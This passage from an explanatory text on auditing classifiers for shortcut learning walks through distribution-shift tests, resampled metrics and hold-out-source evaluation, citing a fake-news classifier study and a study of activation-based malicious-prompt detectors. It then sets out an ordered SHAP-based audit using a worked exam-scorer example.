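A shift test measures performance on data in which the suspected link no longer holds. On a new set of exam answers with equal numbers of all four kinds, the scorer would be right half the time, the same as after shuffling length, but these would be real answers. If the new set came from next year's students and they wrote as this year's did, the scorer would again be right 90 per cent of the time, and the test would miss the shortcut.

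Verma's results show how much depends on the shift. The figures below are for the best of four linear classifiers on the ordinary split.

| Test articles | Share that are fake | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46% | 0.991 | 0.9995 |
| Later dates | 11% | 0.977 | 0.9993 |
| Other subjects | 12% | 0.807 | 0.987 |
| LIAR, a separate collection | 44% | 0.561 | 0.562 |

For the first three rows, Verma trained on part of the collection and tested on the rest. Testing on later articles barely changed the ranking, because publishers kept the same style over the period. Splitting by date therefore left the shortcut intact in this collection, even though it looks like a realistic test.

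Much of the 18-point drop on other subjects comes from the smaller share of fake articles, so the drop alone is not clear evidence of failure. Suppose the exam scorer grades 100 new answers, only 10 of them correct, and 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones are still long. It passes nine correct answers and nine wrong ones, so its F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.64, although neither the scorer nor the link between length and correctness has changed. When Verma resampled the test articles to restore the original share of fake ones, F1 was 0.943.

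Verma puts the real loss at 5.2 points of average precision, a measure of ranking that does not depend on a threshold. Average precision also tends to fall when the class being detected becomes rarer, so the change in share can affect this figure too, although Verma describes it as immune. AUC, which does not depend on the share, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.987. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and fake articles, fell from 99.1 to 94.8 per cent. The classifier did get worse on new subjects, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

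The model did little better than chance on LIAR, a collection of fact-checked political statements. This is the strongest sign that it had not learned to recognise falsehood, but some of the failure may come from the change in the kind of text, as Verma acknowledges. The LIAR statements average 18 words, while the news articles average 415.

A model can score well on validation data and still rely on a shortcut. Verma also trained DistilBERT, a small neural language model. It scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects but 0.259 on articles from the other subjects, where it labeled almost all of them fake. With the original share of fake articles restored, it scored only 0.689.

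When data come from several sources, the auditor can hold out each source in turn. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 datasets for classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was excluded from training. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could do well by recognising where a prompt came from. These single-class datasets were not the only cause of the gap, because holding out the test dataset still lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on a group of datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

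Fomin also compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn. For 28 to 44 per cent of the top features, the weight collapsed or changed sign, which showed that it had depended on one dataset. Neither Fomin nor Verma tested tree models, but holding out a hospital or an exam board works the same way for tree models, and the auditor could compare SHAP rankings across the retrained models. She would also need to retrain on the full data with different seeds to see how much the rankings move by chance.

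### The order of an audit

The order matters because an auditor who has already seen a suspicious plot can easily choose the settings and tests that confirm it.

1. Record how each column and the label arose, and whether each column will be available when the model is used. This alone can expose leaks such as a labelling rule built from the inputs.
2. Fix the SHAP variant, the background data and the output scale. For a question about reliance, this means interventional SHAP with background rows like those the model will meet.
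3. Inspect the bar, beeswarm and dependence plots, including features whose effects are rare but large.
4. Name the suspects and, for each one, the columns that could stand in for it. Write down the intended feature as well, and keep it out of the suspect's group.
5. Run the tests, starting with edits and conflict cases because they examine the deployed model. Decide beforehand which results would clear the suspect.
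6. Repeat the work over retrained models if the claim concerns the training procedure and not just the deployed model.

For the exam scorer, the first step is incomplete because the school has no record of the marks the scorer learned from. The school does know that both columns describe the answer itself and will be available in use. Interventional SHAP, with all 100 answers as background, then gives length 72 per cent of the total attribution, and the dots for length form two separate clusters. Length is the suspected shortcut, correctness is the intended feature, and no other columns could be proxies.

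The auditor decides to clear length if changing it reverses few verdicts and the scorer gets most of the conflict cases right. Instead, changing length reverses every verdict, and the scorer gets every conflict case wrong. Shuffling length lowers the scorer's accuracy to about 50 per cent. She can't repeat the original training without length, because the marks are missing, but she doesn't need that or the last step to make a claim about this scorer.

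The evidence supports this conclusion:

On these 100 answers, the scorer passes every long answer and fails every short one. Changing whether an answer is correct never changes the verdict, and the scorer misjudges all ten answers that are long but incorrect or short but correct.

It does not support this one:

> The scorer rewards length because it learned from graders who preferred long answers.

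Graders who favored long answers could have produced this scorer, but so could fair graders if the training data included hardly any long wrong answers or short correct ones. The tests can't distinguish these two causes because they examine only the finished model and its answers. To tell them apart, the school would have to find the original marks and check whether longer answers got higher marks than equally good shorter ones.
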